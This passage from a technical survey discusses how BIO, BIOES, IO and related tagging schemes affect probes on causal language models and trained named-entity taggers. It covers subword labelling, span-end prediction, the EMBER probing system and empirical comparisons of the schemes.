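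DeformAr's default puts B-PER on "Na" and excludes the other two pieces from training. It also supports labelling the last piece or all of them. *BioMegatron* (2020), a language model for biomedical text, illustrates two of these choices with "undifferentiated", whose four pieces become either B B B B or B X X X. *Sentence Identification with BOS and EOS Label Combinations* (2023), which uses the same tags to find sentences, follows another rule: a piece gets B if it contains the span's first character, and the later pieces of the span get I.

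For a name "Nadim Khan", with "Khan" as a single token, the options look like this.

| Convention | Na | ##di | ##m | Khan | Onset target detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece, rest ignored | B | – | – | I | The start of the name, judged at word starts |
| B, then I | B | I | I | I | The first token of the name |
| B copied to all pieces | B | B | B | I | Any part of the name's first word |
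| Last piece, rest ignored | – | – | B | I | The name's first word, once complete |

Copying B to a word's later pieces breaks the definition of onset, because "##di" is labeled positive although the token before it is in the same span. In ordinary BIO, the tags B B B would also mean three separate names. Copying also makes the number of B labels depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary. For chemical names, BioMegatron reports 1.75 pieces per word with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries and 1.48 with one of 50,000.

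Labelling the first piece of a name B and the rest I keeps the definition intact but makes B too easy to tell from I within a span. Pieces such as "##di" cannot start a word, so they almost never start a name. A probe could therefore score well on B against I by recognising continuation pieces, without any information about names. Scoring only one piece per word avoids this.

In a causal model, though, it matters a lot which piece that is. At "Na", the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the word, so a probe has to use those two letters and the preceding text to predict whether a name has started. At "##m", the model has processed the whole word. Dukić and Šnajder scored only the first piece of each word, and Dukić's thesis describes a training loss that also counts only first pieces. Part of the large gain from removing the mask may therefore come from giving the model access to the end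 of the *same word*. This would also help explain why chunking gained so little, since common words are seldom split. Probing the last piece would avoid this problem without removing the mask.

Predictions for pieces also have to be converted back into predictions for words, which can introduce errors. *CLaC at SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023) describes a tagger that predicts BIO tags for each piece and then has to align its spans with word boundaries. *LAMB* (2026), a paper on a language model for Latin, reports an error in the code of an earlier study by Beersmans and colleagues, which stored the tags as integers and averaged them over a word's pieces. If the predictions were B-PERS for "Marco" and I-GRP for "mannus", the average was 3.5, which the code truncated to 3, the number for B-LOC. "Marcomannus" was therefore tagged as a place, although neither of its pieces had been.

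An annotated entity sometimes starts in the middle of a word. *A Byte-sized Approach to Named Entity Recognition* (2018) notes that this is common in biomedical text. If annotators mark only the protein in "anti-CD20", a B on the whole word puts the onset too early. That paper's tagger labels individual bytes instead, which a probe on a language model can't do unless the model reads bytes.

### A probe for chunk onsets

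*FBS* adds modules to a causal model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and one of them groups tokens into chunks. The *FBS* softmax probe, introduced earlier, has a boundary target with the tags B, I, O and S. With no E tag, the target marks the end of a chunk only when the chunk has a single token.

The labels come from software, with no human annotation. A Chinese word segmenter proposes chunks of two to six characters, and a list of idioms overrides it where the two overlap. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so adjacent chunks should be common. When one chunk directly follows another, a probe can't find the onset by detecting where text outside a chunk ends, so this is a harder test of the boundary than most English names.

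The main score is the average F1 across the four tags. It was 0.80 for the original model, 0.82 for FBS without the chunk module and 0.88 for the full system. The improvement is less surprising given that FBS trained the chunk module on the same kind of labels that the probe predicted. Without that supervision, the score fell to 0.79, about the same as the original model. The result shows that training on boundaries makes them easier to read from the activations, but it gives no reason to think that the added modules learn boundaries without such training.

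That average also mixes onset with other distinctions. Confusing B with S lowers it, although both tags mark the first token of a chunk and differ only in whether the chunk continues. FBS also defines Boundary-F1, which treats B and S as one boundary class and compares the predicted boundary positions with the labelled ones. This score measures exactly the onset target, first tokens against all others, but FBS uses it only as an auxiliary diagnostic.

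If a token only partly overlaps the start of a chunk, FBS tags it O and gives B to the first token completely inside the chunk. The rule in *Sentence Identification with BOS and EOS Label Combinations* would instead put B on the overlapping token. Under the FBS rule, a probe that detected the true start of such a chunk would be marked wrong for firing one token early.

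## Span end: what the E and S tags add

To extract a name from a text, a probe has to find its last token, which BIOES marks with E or S, as well as its first. With $m_i$ for membership and $c_i$ for the link between tokens $i-1$ and $i$, as before, the end target is

$$e_i = m_i\,(1 - c_{i+1}),$$

with $c_{n+1}=0$ after the last token of the text. The formula is the one for onset, except that it uses the link to the next token instead of the link to the previous one. In the running sentence, the end target is 1 at "Maria", "Anna", "Polo" and "Festival". Every span has one first token and one last token, so the two targets have equally many positives in any text. If a probe scores lower on ends than on onsets, the rarity of the label can't be the reason.

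Both new tags record whether the next token continues the span:

| BIO tag | Next token continues the span | Span ends here |
|---|---|---|
| B | B ("Marco", "New") | S ("Maria", "Anna") |
| I | I ("York", "Film") | E ("Polo", "Festival") |

The training loss of a BIOES probe splits in the same way. For a token whose correct tag is S,

$$-\log p_S = -\log(p_B+p_S)\;-\;\log\frac{p_S}{p_B+p_S}.$$

The first term is the loss for the BIO tag B, and the second is the loss for predicting that the span ends. Over a whole text, the BIOES loss is therefore a BIO loss on all tokens plus the end loss that E and S add on tokens inside spans.

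### The missing next token

If the running sentence ended with "diary at the New York office", "York" would be tagged E instead of I. A causal model's activations at "York" don't depend on the next word, so a probe on them can predict E or I only from the text so far, as with "Marco" when "Polo" was missing.

Let $\pi_i = P(e_i = 1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$ be the probability that a span ends at token $i$, given everything up to that token. No probe can expect to be right more often than $\max(\pi_i, 1-\pi_i)$. If 70% of texts with this beginning went on to complete a longer name, the best guess at "York" would be "not the end", and it would be wrong 30% of the time. The data processing inequality gives the matching limit for the log loss:

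$$H\!\left(e_i \mid h_i^{(\ell)}\right) \;\ge\; H\!\left(e_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_i\right).$$

$H$ is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty left about the label once the quantity after the bar is known. A larger probe or a better layer can bring the loss closer to the right-hand side but not below it. Most tokens are easier to label than "York". After "San", a name almost certainly continues, and after "Marco Polo" it has probably ended, so the average limit on accuracy may still be high.

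The probability $\pi_i$ can also be written as a sum over possible next tokens $v$:

$$\pi_i = \sum_v P(x_{i+1}=v \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\; P(e_i=1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_i,\,x_{i+1}=v).$$

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so they learn to estimate the first factor. An end probe could therefore score well by picking up how much more probability the model assigns to "Film" than to "office". Such a score would measure how predictable the text is and how well the model predicts it, without showing that the model stores a boundary.

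This limit also depends on who wrote the text. When a model generates text by always choosing its most probable next token, the text so far determines that token. An end probe could therefore do better on the model's own output than on newspaper articles, even if the model represents names the same way in both.

BIO labels avoid most of the problem. "York" is I in both versions of the sentence, and the labels differ only at the next token, which is I for "Film" and O for "office". The model has already read that token when the probe labels it. A BIO probe on a causal model can therefore find the end of a name one token late, whereas a BIOES probe has to predict it at the name's last token.

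### EMBER

*Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers* provides the most detailed evidence on span ends in frozen causal models. It presents EMBER, a name tagger that Popovič and Färber designed to label names while a model generates text, without changing the model or running a second one. Both of EMBER's probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

The type probe reads a single layer and predicts a typed BIO tag for each token. For a given pair of tokens, the span probe takes as input the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one in every head of every layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so the input for each pair is 1,200 numbers.

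Popovič and Färber trained the span probe in three ways:

- For two neighbouring tokens, it predicts whether they belong to the same name, which is the quantity $c_i$ above.
- From the attention that a name's last token pays to its first, it predicts whether those two tokens are the boundaries of a name.
- It makes the same prediction from the attention that the token *after* the name pays to the name's first token.

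They gave the reason for the third version with the same example, that "New York" could be part of "New York Film Festival".

To combine the two probes' outputs, the system then copies the type predicted at a name's last token to the rest of the name. If the type probe labels "Festival" as an event, "New" and "York" become part of an event too, even if the probe labelled them as a place. The table gives span-level F1 for GPT-2 XL on validation data.

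| Method | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| BIO probe alone, token by token | 71.09 | 64.41 |
| Type copied back between neighbours in the same name | 87.33 | 71.96 |
| Every span from the attention probe, typed by its last token | 90.52 | 76.52 |
| Only spans that both probes support | 90.47 | 79.36 |

The last method, which Popovič and Färber chose for their later experiments, improves on the BIO probe by 19 points on CoNLL-2003 and 15 on OntoNotes. Copying types between neighbours supplies 16 of the 19 points on CoNLL-2003 and about half of the gain on OntoNotes. That step repairs names whose tokens had different types, which is a separate problem from locating the last token, so finding ends does not account for the whole gain. The BIO probe alone had a precision of 65% and a recall of 79% on CoNLL-2003, which would be expected if it often broke long names into several short ones.

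The probes also differ in their inputs, with the BIO probe using activations from one layer at one token and the span probe using attention from all layers for a pair of tokens. Popovič and Färber did not train a BIOES probe on the BIO probe's activations, so their results cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of the input.

A cleaner comparison is between the two versions of the span probe used to find a name's boundaries. They have the same target and the same kind of features, and differ only in which token the attention is read from.

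| GPT-2 XL, validation F1 | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last token | 91.07 | 81.46 |
| Attention from the following token | 94.20 | 83.92 |

Reading from the following token scored 1.4 to 4.2 points higher for all seven models on both datasets. These scores come from individual token pairs, so they are not comparable with the whole-sentence scores in the previous table. The improvement fits the argument about unseen continuations, but it is modest, and the last token alone already gives 91 on CoNLL-2003. In news text, it seems usually easy to guess where a name ends. The experiment also doesn't rule out that some of the gain comes from the following token attending to names in a distinctive way.

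One extra token is not always enough to tell where a name ends. Popovič and Färber show the system's output step by step for a sentence that begins "Paul Atreides is". At "Atreides", the span probe gave "Paul" a score of 0.7 as a complete name. At "is", it gave "Paul Atreides" 0.9, and the system replaced the shorter name. "The Bank of" is harder, because whether the name ended at "Bank" depends on the word after "of".

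On the test sets, the full system reached 85.14 on CoNLL-2003 and 79.26 on OntoNotes, against 94.6 and 91.9 for the best fine-tuned taggers in the comparison. More of the errors came from finding the names than from classifying them by type. Given the correct spans, a probe on the last token of each name predicted its type with an F1 of 95.46 on CoNLL-2003 and 92.73 on OntoNotes. The gap was larger on BC5CDR, a dataset of chemicals and diseases, where classifying the mentions scored 98.89 and finding them scored 75.45.

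Another weakness of the attention probe is that its score depends partly on how many heads a model has, which makes comparisons between models risky. GPT-2 XL beat GPT-J, which is about four times larger but has only 448 heads. Pythia models with the same number of heads scored almost the same despite very different sizes. The number of heads is not the whole explanation, because two Llama-3.2 models with 512 and 672 heads roughly matched GPT-2 XL.

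The other weakness appeared on text that GPT-2 XL had generated. Popovič and Färber had the model continue 50 news texts and labelled the names by hand. The span probe found 88% of the names in the prompts but 70% in the continuations, while typing was unaffected. Training the span probe on generated text removed the gap. Attention patterns around names apparently differ between prompts and generated text, so a low score on span ends in generated text may only mean that the probe wasn't trained on such text.

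### Holding a name and marking its end

Successfully typing a name from its last token shows that the activation there contains a lot of information about the name. It doesn't show that the activation contains information that the name is over, which is what an end probe needs.

There is good evidence for the first. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out a complete name from the activation at its last token. They took that activation from one layer and fed it back into the same model in place of an ordinary input vector. A second vector, trained while the model stayed frozen, prompted the model to produce the name. The names came from CoNLL-2003, and 87% of those in the test set had two or more tokens.

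Given only the activation, the best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. As a control, Morand and colleagues trained new prompting vectors to recover random three-token sequences that ended at the end of a word, and exact matches fell to 9%. The last token of a name therefore holds more about the tokens before it than the last token of an arbitrary sequence. Names that were common in training data were much easier to recover than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than length.

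Some failures show that the model relies more on recalling a known entity than on storing the exact string. For example, Phi-2, a model with about 2.5 billion parameters, turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon" and "Major" into "John Major". Averaging the activations of all the name's tokens worked better than using only the last token's, so the last token does not hold all the information about the name.

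When the original text was available as well, Phi-2 reproduced 93% of the names, compared with 19% for the random sequences. The model could copy the name from the text but had to find where it started, so this result is evidence that the model can locate a name's start from its end. Morand and colleagues always extracted the activation at the token that annotators had marked as last, so the test did not require the model to distinguish "Festival" from "York".

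They also tried the method on every token of a few sentences. For "The City of Lights iconic landmark", layer 21 of Phi-2 produced "City" at "City", "City of" at "of" and "City of Lights" at "Lights". The first two outputs are unfinished names, but the prompting vector was trained only to produce names and could not mark one as incomplete. These outputs therefore don't show whether the model distinguishes "City of" from a complete name.

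Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, come closer to the second claim. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from an activation. At the last token of a well-known entity, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on that token and the ones before it fell sharply within the first few layers. The same happened at the last tokens of words split into several pieces, but not at earlier tokens of the entities. An end probe could in principle use this difference between last and earlier tokens.

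However, the effect worked poorly for finding spans. Feucht and colleagues scored token sequences by how much information disappeared inside them and used the scores to divide documents into units. On Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or entities, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. The method recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. Loss of token identity may accompany the end of a familiar name, but it is not reliable enough to locate names.

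In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some attention heads single out last tokens when a model copies text. They put a known entity in a string of random tokens and repeated the string, stopping just before the entity. The heads that did most to promote the entity's later tokens tended to attend to the last token of its first occurrence, though the correlation was only 0.44 in Llama-2-7b. Attention also spread to earlier tokens, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model may treat "window" and "p" as a complete unit if it guesses that the word is "windowpane".

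Both findings fit a weaker version of the second claim. A causal model's activations at "York" are identical in "at the New York office" and "at the New York Film Festival", so any trace there can indicate that a known name is complete, but not that the annotated span ends. For a name like "Star Wars", the point where the name is complete and the end of the span usually coincide, because "Star" alone is not a likely mention of the film. They differ when a shorter name begins a longer one.

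An end probe should therefore be tested separately on names that begin with a shorter name, such as "New York Film Festival". A name could have ended at "York", but "New York Film" is not a known name. A probe that fires on "York" but not on "Film" has learned to detect possible ends. It could still score well overall, because most names do not begin with a shorter one.

### When the next token is visible

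A bidirectional encoder has access to "Film" or "office" when it processes "York", so the end target has no special disadvantage. Span onset depends on a token's link to the token on its left, and span end on its link to the token on its right, and the encoder can use both. Removing the causal mask or repeating the input, as in the fine-tuning experiments on onset, gives a causal model the same information. As with onset, a probe could still take a shortcut by checking whether the next token is ordinary text, but this check fails at "Anna".

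Cutting a sentence off after "York" is a simple way to check how much an encoder uses the words that follow. Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, ran a similar test on complete taggers. They gave BERT and several recurrent networks each sentence one word at a time and recorded how often the models changed labels they had already assigned. The tasks included tagging names and phrases in BIO format. BERT performed best on complete sentences but deteriorated more than the recurrent networks when sentences arrived in parts. Delaying each label until one or two more words had arrived reduced this deterioration.

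Adding an ending invented by GPT-2 also helped. These endings had almost no words in common with the real ones, so part of BERT's difficulty probably came from the sentences being cut short rather than from the loss of particular words. In a probing study that cuts sentences to test for end information, the cut itself may likewise change the activations.

With BIOES labels, such a tagger would have to revise more. Suppose it recognises "New York Film Festival" from the first word and treats whatever it has read as the complete text. Its tags for the name would run as follows:

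| Words read | BIO | BIOES |
|---|---|---|
| New | B | S |
| New York | B I | B E |
| New York Film | B I I | B I E |
| New York Film Festival | B I I I | B I I E |

When text is tagged one token at a time, BIO tags never change once assigned, but a BIOES tagger must change the previous tag at each token of a name after the first. A name of $L$ tokens therefore requires $L-1$ corrections even if the tagger makes no mistakes. A probe on a causal model reads activations computed from the same partial texts, but it cannot revise them afterwards.

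## How the choice of scheme affects trained taggers

A name extractor only has to output the right spans, so its developers can choose whichever tagging scheme gives the best results. Researchers have compared the schemes for this purpose since at least 2006. Most of these comparisons predate 2025 and use taggers much older than today's language models, and their results conflict on whether BIOES is better than BIO.

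### Two early comparisons

Papers that prefer BIOES often cite a 2009 experiment by Ratinov and Roth, who trained the same tagger with BIO and with BILOU, their name for BIOES. They trained it on CoNLL-2003 and also tested it, without retraining, on MUC7, another news collection.

| Data | F1 counted over | BIO | BILOU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 development | Whole names | 93.61 | 93.28 | −0.33 |
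| CoNLL-2003 test | Whole names | 89.15 | 90.57 | +1.42 |
| MUC7 development | Tokens | 86.76 | 88.09 | +1.33 |
| MUC7 test | Tokens | 85.15 | 85.62 | +0.47 |

Ratinov and Roth conclude that BILOU significantly outperforms BIO, but they give no significance test, and BIO scored higher on one of the four sets. The CoNLL-2003 training and development sets are news from August 1996, while the test set is from December and many of its names are different. BILOU may have helped mainly with unfamiliar names, though four results are too few to show this.

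They scored MUC7 by token because its annotators had followed different rules from CoNLL's. In "Virgin Global Challenger", the name of a balloon, the MUC7 annotators marked only "Virgin", whereas the CoNLL rules would include all three words. Token scores depend little on exact boundaries, so the gains on MUC7 suggest that BILOU also changed which words the tagger recognised as parts of names.

The scheme affected the tagger's inputs as well as its targets. The tagger worked from left to right, and its features for each word included the tags it had given the previous two words and the tags it had given the same word earlier in the text. For "Australia", those earlier tags might be L-ORG twice (the last word of an organisation's name) and U-LOC three times (a complete place name). With BIO, they would be I-ORG and B-LOC, and B-LOC doesn't show whether "Australia" was the complete name. Some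 of BILOU's advantage could have come from these more informative features, which a probe doesn't have.

Siefkes (2006) had found almost the opposite three years earlier in *A Comparison of Tagging Strategies for Statistical Information Extraction*. He used a linear classifier called Winnow to fill slots such as the speaker and start time of a seminar, or the buyer and seller in a company takeover. He kept the classifier's input features fixed and varied only the scheme. He scored complete slot fillers and averaged the scores over five or ten random splits of the data. The table shows the number of slots, out of 13, on which each scheme did significantly worse than BIO, for each of two ways of training the classifier.

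| Scheme | Incremental training | Batch training |
|---|---|---|
| IO | 2 | 1 |
| IOB1 | 1 | 1 |
| BIOES | 5 | 7 |
| Separate classifiers for first and last tokens | 3 | 4 |
| BIA | 0 | 0 |

No scheme was significantly better than BIO on any slot. BIOES did worst, and the simple IO scheme came close to BIO. The location of the company being bought was a hard slot for every scheme, with F1 scores of 27.4 for BIO, 29.3 for IO and 15.7 for BIOES.

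IO scored 82.0 on speakers, clearly below BIO's 85.4. Siefkes mentions that two speakers' names may be separated only by a line break, in which case IO merges them. But IOB1, which has a tag for separating adjacent names, also scored 82.0. Merging is therefore probably not the main cause of IO's lower score, unless adjacent names were too rare for the classifier to learn that tag. Marking the first word of every name seems to help even when no other name is adjacent.

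Siefkes proposed BIA, which adds a tag, A, to BIO. The A tag marks the end of a span and goes on the first token after it, unless that token starts another span. In the running sentence, the token "'s" after "Marco Polo" would have the tag A. BIA performed as well as BIO.

### Comparisons with LSTM networks

By 2016 the standard tagger was a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of recurrent networks that read the sentence in opposite directions, usually with a conditional random field (CRF) on top. Lample, Ballesteros and colleagues built an influential one in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016). They used BIOES but reported no significant improvement over BIO, and they did not print the scores.

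Single comparisons like these are hard to trust because neural taggers vary a lot from one training run to the next. In *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed. On CoNLL-2003 names, the median difference in F1 within a pair was 0.38 points. On the ACE 2005 corpus, which marks every phrase that refers to an entity (including "U.S. president"), the median was 0.72 points and the largest difference was 8.23.

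To compare design choices despite this noise, Reimers and Gurevych randomly sampled network configurations, varying settings such as the word vectors and the number of layers, and trained each configuration once with every option. They used about 100 configurations per task to compare tagging schemes. Each cell below gives the share of configurations in which a scheme had the best F1, followed by its median F1 difference from the scheme that was best most often.

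| Task | Configurations | BIO | IOB1 | BIOES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking (CoNLL-2000) | 106 | 38.7% (−0.07) | 4.7% (−0.34) | 56.6% |
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | 98 | 40.8% (−0.09) | 7.1% (−0.46) | 52.0% |
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 106 | 88.7% | 0.0% (−1.90) | 11.3% (−1.01) |
| Events (TempEval-3) | 107 | 47.7% | 9.3% (−0.34) | 43.0% (−0.05) |

All scores count whole spans. IOB1 did worst on every task. BIOES had the best score more often than BIO on chunking and name recognition, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference between BIO and BIOES was on ACE 2005, where BIO was better by about a point.

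The events task shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. Every event in its training data is a single word, so BIO tags each one B and BIOES tags each one S. The schemes differ here only in that letter, so the gap between them is noise. The median gaps on chunking and names, 0.07 and 0.09, are hardly larger than the 0.05 on events.

Reimers and Gurevych don't explain why BIOES did badly on ACE 2005. One possible reason is that there may have been too few examples of each tag, since with seven entity types BIOES raises the number of tags from 15 to 29. On chunking it raises the number from 23 to 45 and did fine with fewer training sentences, but nearly every word in the chunking data belongs to a phrase, so each tag may still have had more examples. Reimers and Gurevych recommend BIO because it performs about as well as BIOES with less overhead.

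Kocaman and Talby (2020), in *Biomedical Named Entity Recognition at Scale*, also chose BIO after trying BIOES in an LSTM tagger for medical text. With BIOES, the tagger converged quickly and then stopped improving on new data. They give no scores and describe BIO with the rule for IOB1, so their account is weak evidence about either scheme.

### Comparisons that include IO

Reimers and Gurevych left out IO, which has the drawback of merging adjacent names when used to extract them. Several studies have found IO as good as the finer schemes or better, but some of them scored it in a way that may have raised its results.

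If a tagger finds "York Film Festival" but misses "New", it gets no credit under a whole-span score but most of the credit under a token score. Token scores therefore understate the benefit of any tag that improves boundaries. They also don't penalize IO for merging "Anna" with "Marco Polo", because every token is still correctly tagged as inside a name. Scores that require the exact tag on each token put finer schemes at a further disadvantage, since a BIOES tagger can confuse I with E, while IO uses the same tag for both positions.

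*Comparative Analysis between Notations to Classify Named Entities using Conditional Random Fields* (Amaral, Buffet and Vieira, 2015) compared IO with BILOU, but not with BIO, on HAREM, a Portuguese corpus with ten categories of names. IO gave a higher F1 in all ten. Most of the differences were around a point or less, such as 63.25 against 62.23 for persons, and the largest was 19.74 against 14.34 for events. IO also scored higher in a second experiment with four categories. Amaral and colleagues don't specify whether they scored tokens or whole names, so part of IO's advantage could come from the scoring.

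*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) scored whole entities, so token scoring can't explain its results. It is a benchmark for weak supervision, in which simple rules replace human annotators. A rule might mark every word from a list of diseases. The rules often disagree, and a "label model" combines their votes into one tag per token. The table gives F1 for the simplest label model, a majority vote, on six of the eight datasets.

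| Dataset | Entity types | IO | BIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 1 | 78.44 | 72.37 |
| Laptop-Review | 1 | 73.27 | 67.43 |
| BC5CDR | 2 | 83.49 | 81.71 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 4 | 60.36 | 61.73 |
| WikiGold | 4 | 52.24 | 55.30 |
| OntoNotes | 18 | 58.85 | 57.89 |

IO was better with one or two entity types, and the results were mixed elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues explain that with BIO a label model can output impossible tag sequences. Suppose one rule marks "breast cancer" and another marks "hereditary breast cancer". Both rules tag "breast" as I under IO, but under BIO one tags it B and the other I, although both mark it as part of a disease name. IO's advantage has at least one large exception, since the label model FlyingSquid scored 60.89 on laptop reviews with BIO and 28.74 with IO.

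In *Comparative Analysis of Extrinsic Factors for NER in French*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a CRF on scanned historical newspapers. The original annotation was in IO, so any touching names of the same type were already merged. The researchers derived BIO and BIOES tags from it automatically and converted all output back to IO for scoring. All three versions of the training data therefore described the same spans, which separates the effect of the tags on learning from the effect of merging names.

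| Input to the CRF | IO | BIO | BIOES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 62.41 | 61.33 | 62.57 |
| Words and parts of speech | 63.39 | 64.58 | 65.62 |

The finer tags added no information about the spans, so the gain of 2.2 points with parts of speech must come from how the CRF learns, or from chance. The test set has only 941 names, so one point of recall is about nine names. Without parts of speech, BIO did worse than IO, and BIOES did about as well as IO.

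*Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) reports the opposite order for Korean, where BIO gave a higher F1 than BIOES with both a CRF and neural models. The result comes from a 2024 article by Chen, Lim and Park. Jungyeul Park also worked on the French study.

### Ruling out impossible sequences

The usual argument for BIOES is that its extra tags let a CRF, which scores each transition between adjacent tags, rule out more invalid sequences. The table lists the untyped tags that can validly follow each tag.

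| Tag | Next tag in BIO | Next tag in BIOES |
|---|---|---|
| O | O, B | O, B, S |
| B | O, B, I | I, E |
| I | O, B, I | I, E |
| E | – | O, B, S |
| S | – | O, B, S |

With one entity type, BIO forbids one of the nine possible transitions between tags (O to I), BIOES forbids 12 of 25, and IO forbids none. With the four entity types of CoNLL-2003, BIO forbids 28 of 81 and BIOES forbids 192 of 289. Lample and colleagues note that once a tagger confidently labels a word I, BIOES allows only I or E for the next word.

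To see how this could help, suppose a tagger has correctly tagged "New York" as B I and now has to tag "Film" and "Festival" before the full stop. The scores below are invented. Allowed steps add 0, and any tag not listed scores too low to matter.

| Token | BIO scores | BIOES scores |
|---|---|---|
| Film | I 2.0, O 0.5 | I 2.0, E −1.0, O 0.5 |
| Festival | I 1.0, O 1.2 | E 1.0, O 1.2 |

With BIO, the best sequence is I O, which scores 3.2 against 3.0 for I I, so the tagger outputs "New York Film" and misses the last word. BIOES does not allow I O, because a multi-word name must end with E. Of the remaining choices, E O scores 0.2 and I E scores 3.0, so the tagger picks I E and finds the complete name.

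The repair works because BIOES has a separate tag, E, for the last word of a multi-word name, so the tagger can give E a low score at "Film". In BIO, "Film" has the tag I whether or not the name ends there, and the CRF's score for moving from I to O is the same for every word. Evidence that "Film" is an unlikely last word can therefore affect the result only through the scores for the next token, "Festival". A bidirectional LSTM can use the evidence there, since its scores at each token depend on the whole sentence. This may be why BIOES made so little difference in Reimers and Gurevych's experiments.

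Their comparison of CRFs with softmax classifiers supports the same conclusion. For names, the CRF was better in 90.6% of 235 configurations, by a median of 0.67 points. For events, where the training data contains no multi-word spans, the softmax was slightly better. A softmax network with one LSTM layer produced invalid tags for about 1.5% to 2.0% of names. With three layers, this fell to 0.3% to 0.8%, and the CRF's advantage also shrank. Deeper networks evidently learn to make neighbouring tags consistent on their own, which leaves less for explicit rules to correct. Reimers and Gurevych don't break down the comparison of schemes by classifier, so we can't tell whether BIOES helped more with a CRF.

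The rules don't easily explain the 2009 result either. Ratinov and Roth's tagger chose each tag in turn and never searched for the best complete sequence. When they added such a search to a basic version of the tagger, F1 on the CoNLL-2003 test set rose only from 83.29 to 83.71. They suggest that the search can improve little because names are short and usually have ordinary words between them.

### Fewer examples for each tag

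More tags also mean fewer examples of each. The running sentence has four B tags in BIO, but BIOES splits them into two B and two S. With typed tags, an ordinary linear classifier has separate weights for B-PER, I-PER, E-PER and S-PER, and nothing makes those weights share information about personal names. IO has only I-PER, so every token of every person's name is an example of it. *DeformAr*, which studies Arabic, cites a related argument that position tags make the task harder because a model has to learn a token's type and position together.

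Having fewer examples of each tag would explain why BIOES did so badly on some of Siefkes's slots. In his seminar data, only 9,820 of 139,021 tokens belonged to slot fillers, which he divided among four slots. It doesn't explain the French experiment, though, where organisations were the rarest type, with 1,232 names in the training data against 4,071 for persons. Dividing so few examples among more tags should have hurt organisations most, but Yang and colleagues report that BIOES raised both precision and recall for them by three points.

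### Recent work with transformers

Recent studies of transformers provide less direct evidence because they change more than the scheme. *PANER* (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write each word followed by its tag, and compared the results with an earlier system that wrote BIO tags. The new format had a clearly higher entity-level F1. However, the earlier system trained all of the model's weights for three epochs, while *PANER* trained a small set of added weights for one. *PANER* acknowledges that this may account for part of the difference.

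*From BERT to T5* (2026) compares a "full" and a "simple" tag scheme, which seem to be typed and untyped BIO. The simple scheme raised F1 by 10.9 points for T5, which writes its answer as text. The paper attributes this to T5's difficulty with entity types, so the gain relates to types rather than positions within a name.

Yang and colleagues also replaced their CRF with a bidirectional LSTM that used vectors from FlauBERT, a French transformer, and F1 rose from 65.62 to 79.12. They ran this model only with BIOES, so their results don't show whether the scheme still matters with such vectors. But the 13.5-point rise is several times the largest difference between schemes in their CRF experiments, which suggests that the quality of the vectors matters far more than the tagging scheme.

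### From taggers to probes

The experiments that found near-ties between BIO and BIOES compare taggers by the spans they output, so they don't show that language models encode the ends of names about as well as the starts. A BIO tagger never has to recognise a last token as such, since the next tag shows where the name ended. Two taggers can therefore find the same spans even if only one has learned to detect last tokens.

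Training also changes what the tagger computes. If an LSTM needs information about the next word to choose between I and E, training on BIOES can teach it to carry that information to the last word of the name. A probe, however, has to use the language model's activations as they are. Equal scores from taggers trained on two schemes show that both schemes can be learned, but not which distinctions a language model already makes without training on the task.

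The LSTM taggers read each sentence in both directions, and Ratinov and Roth's features included the next two words, so all of these taggers could use "Film" or "office" when labeling "York". A causal model's activations at "York" contain no information from the words that follow, which affects the end tag most. The tie between BIO and BIOES is therefore a poor guide to how probes for the two schemes would compare on a Llama or GPT model. BIA might suit such probes better, because its A tag falls on the first token at which a causal model can detect that the name is over.

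A standard probe also has no transition scores. Given the invented BIOES scores above, it would choose I for "Film" and O for "Festival", an invalid sequence because the name has no end. A CRF can repair this error given the same scores. The label models in *WRENCH*'s comparison of IO and BIO are more like probes than a CRF is in this respect, since they also treat each token separately.

The shortage of examples does carry over to probes. A typed BIOES probe has to fit four sets of weights per entity type from the same annotated text, so a low score for E-ORG may only mean that the training set contained few multi-token organisation names. Siefkes's experiment is the most relevant to probing because he also trained a linear classifier on fixed features. It suggests that probes trained on small datasets may do worse with BIOES even if the activations contain all the information the labels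 require.

There is an effect in the other direction too. An untyped IO probe separates inside from outside with a single flat boundary in the activation space. A BIOES probe predicts that a token is inside a span whenever any of four tags outscores O:

$$\max(s_B,\, s_I,\, s_E,\, s_S) > s_O,$$

where $s$ is the probe's score for each tag. The resulting boundary can have up to four flat pieces. If first words and last words of names lie in different parts of the space, the BIOES probe could therefore detect membership better than an IO probe on the same activations. That improvement would come from the more flexible classifier, so a researcher should not read it as evidence that the model encodes ends.

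A researcher could measure the effect of the transition rules without further training by decoding a single BIOES probe's scores twice, first choosing the best tag for each token separately and then choosing the best sequence without forbidden transitions. The activations and the probe's weights would be the same both times, so any difference in span-level F1 would come from the rules.

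## Comparing probe scores across schemes

A probe that scores 95% on onset has not necessarily learned more than one that scores 90% on membership, because onset labels are easier to guess. For example, suppose an invented corpus of 1,000 tokens contains 100 names, of which 60 have one token, 30 have two and 10 have three, and no two names touch. Always guessing the more common label would score 90% on onset and 85% on membership.

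| Scheme | Tag counts |
|---|---|
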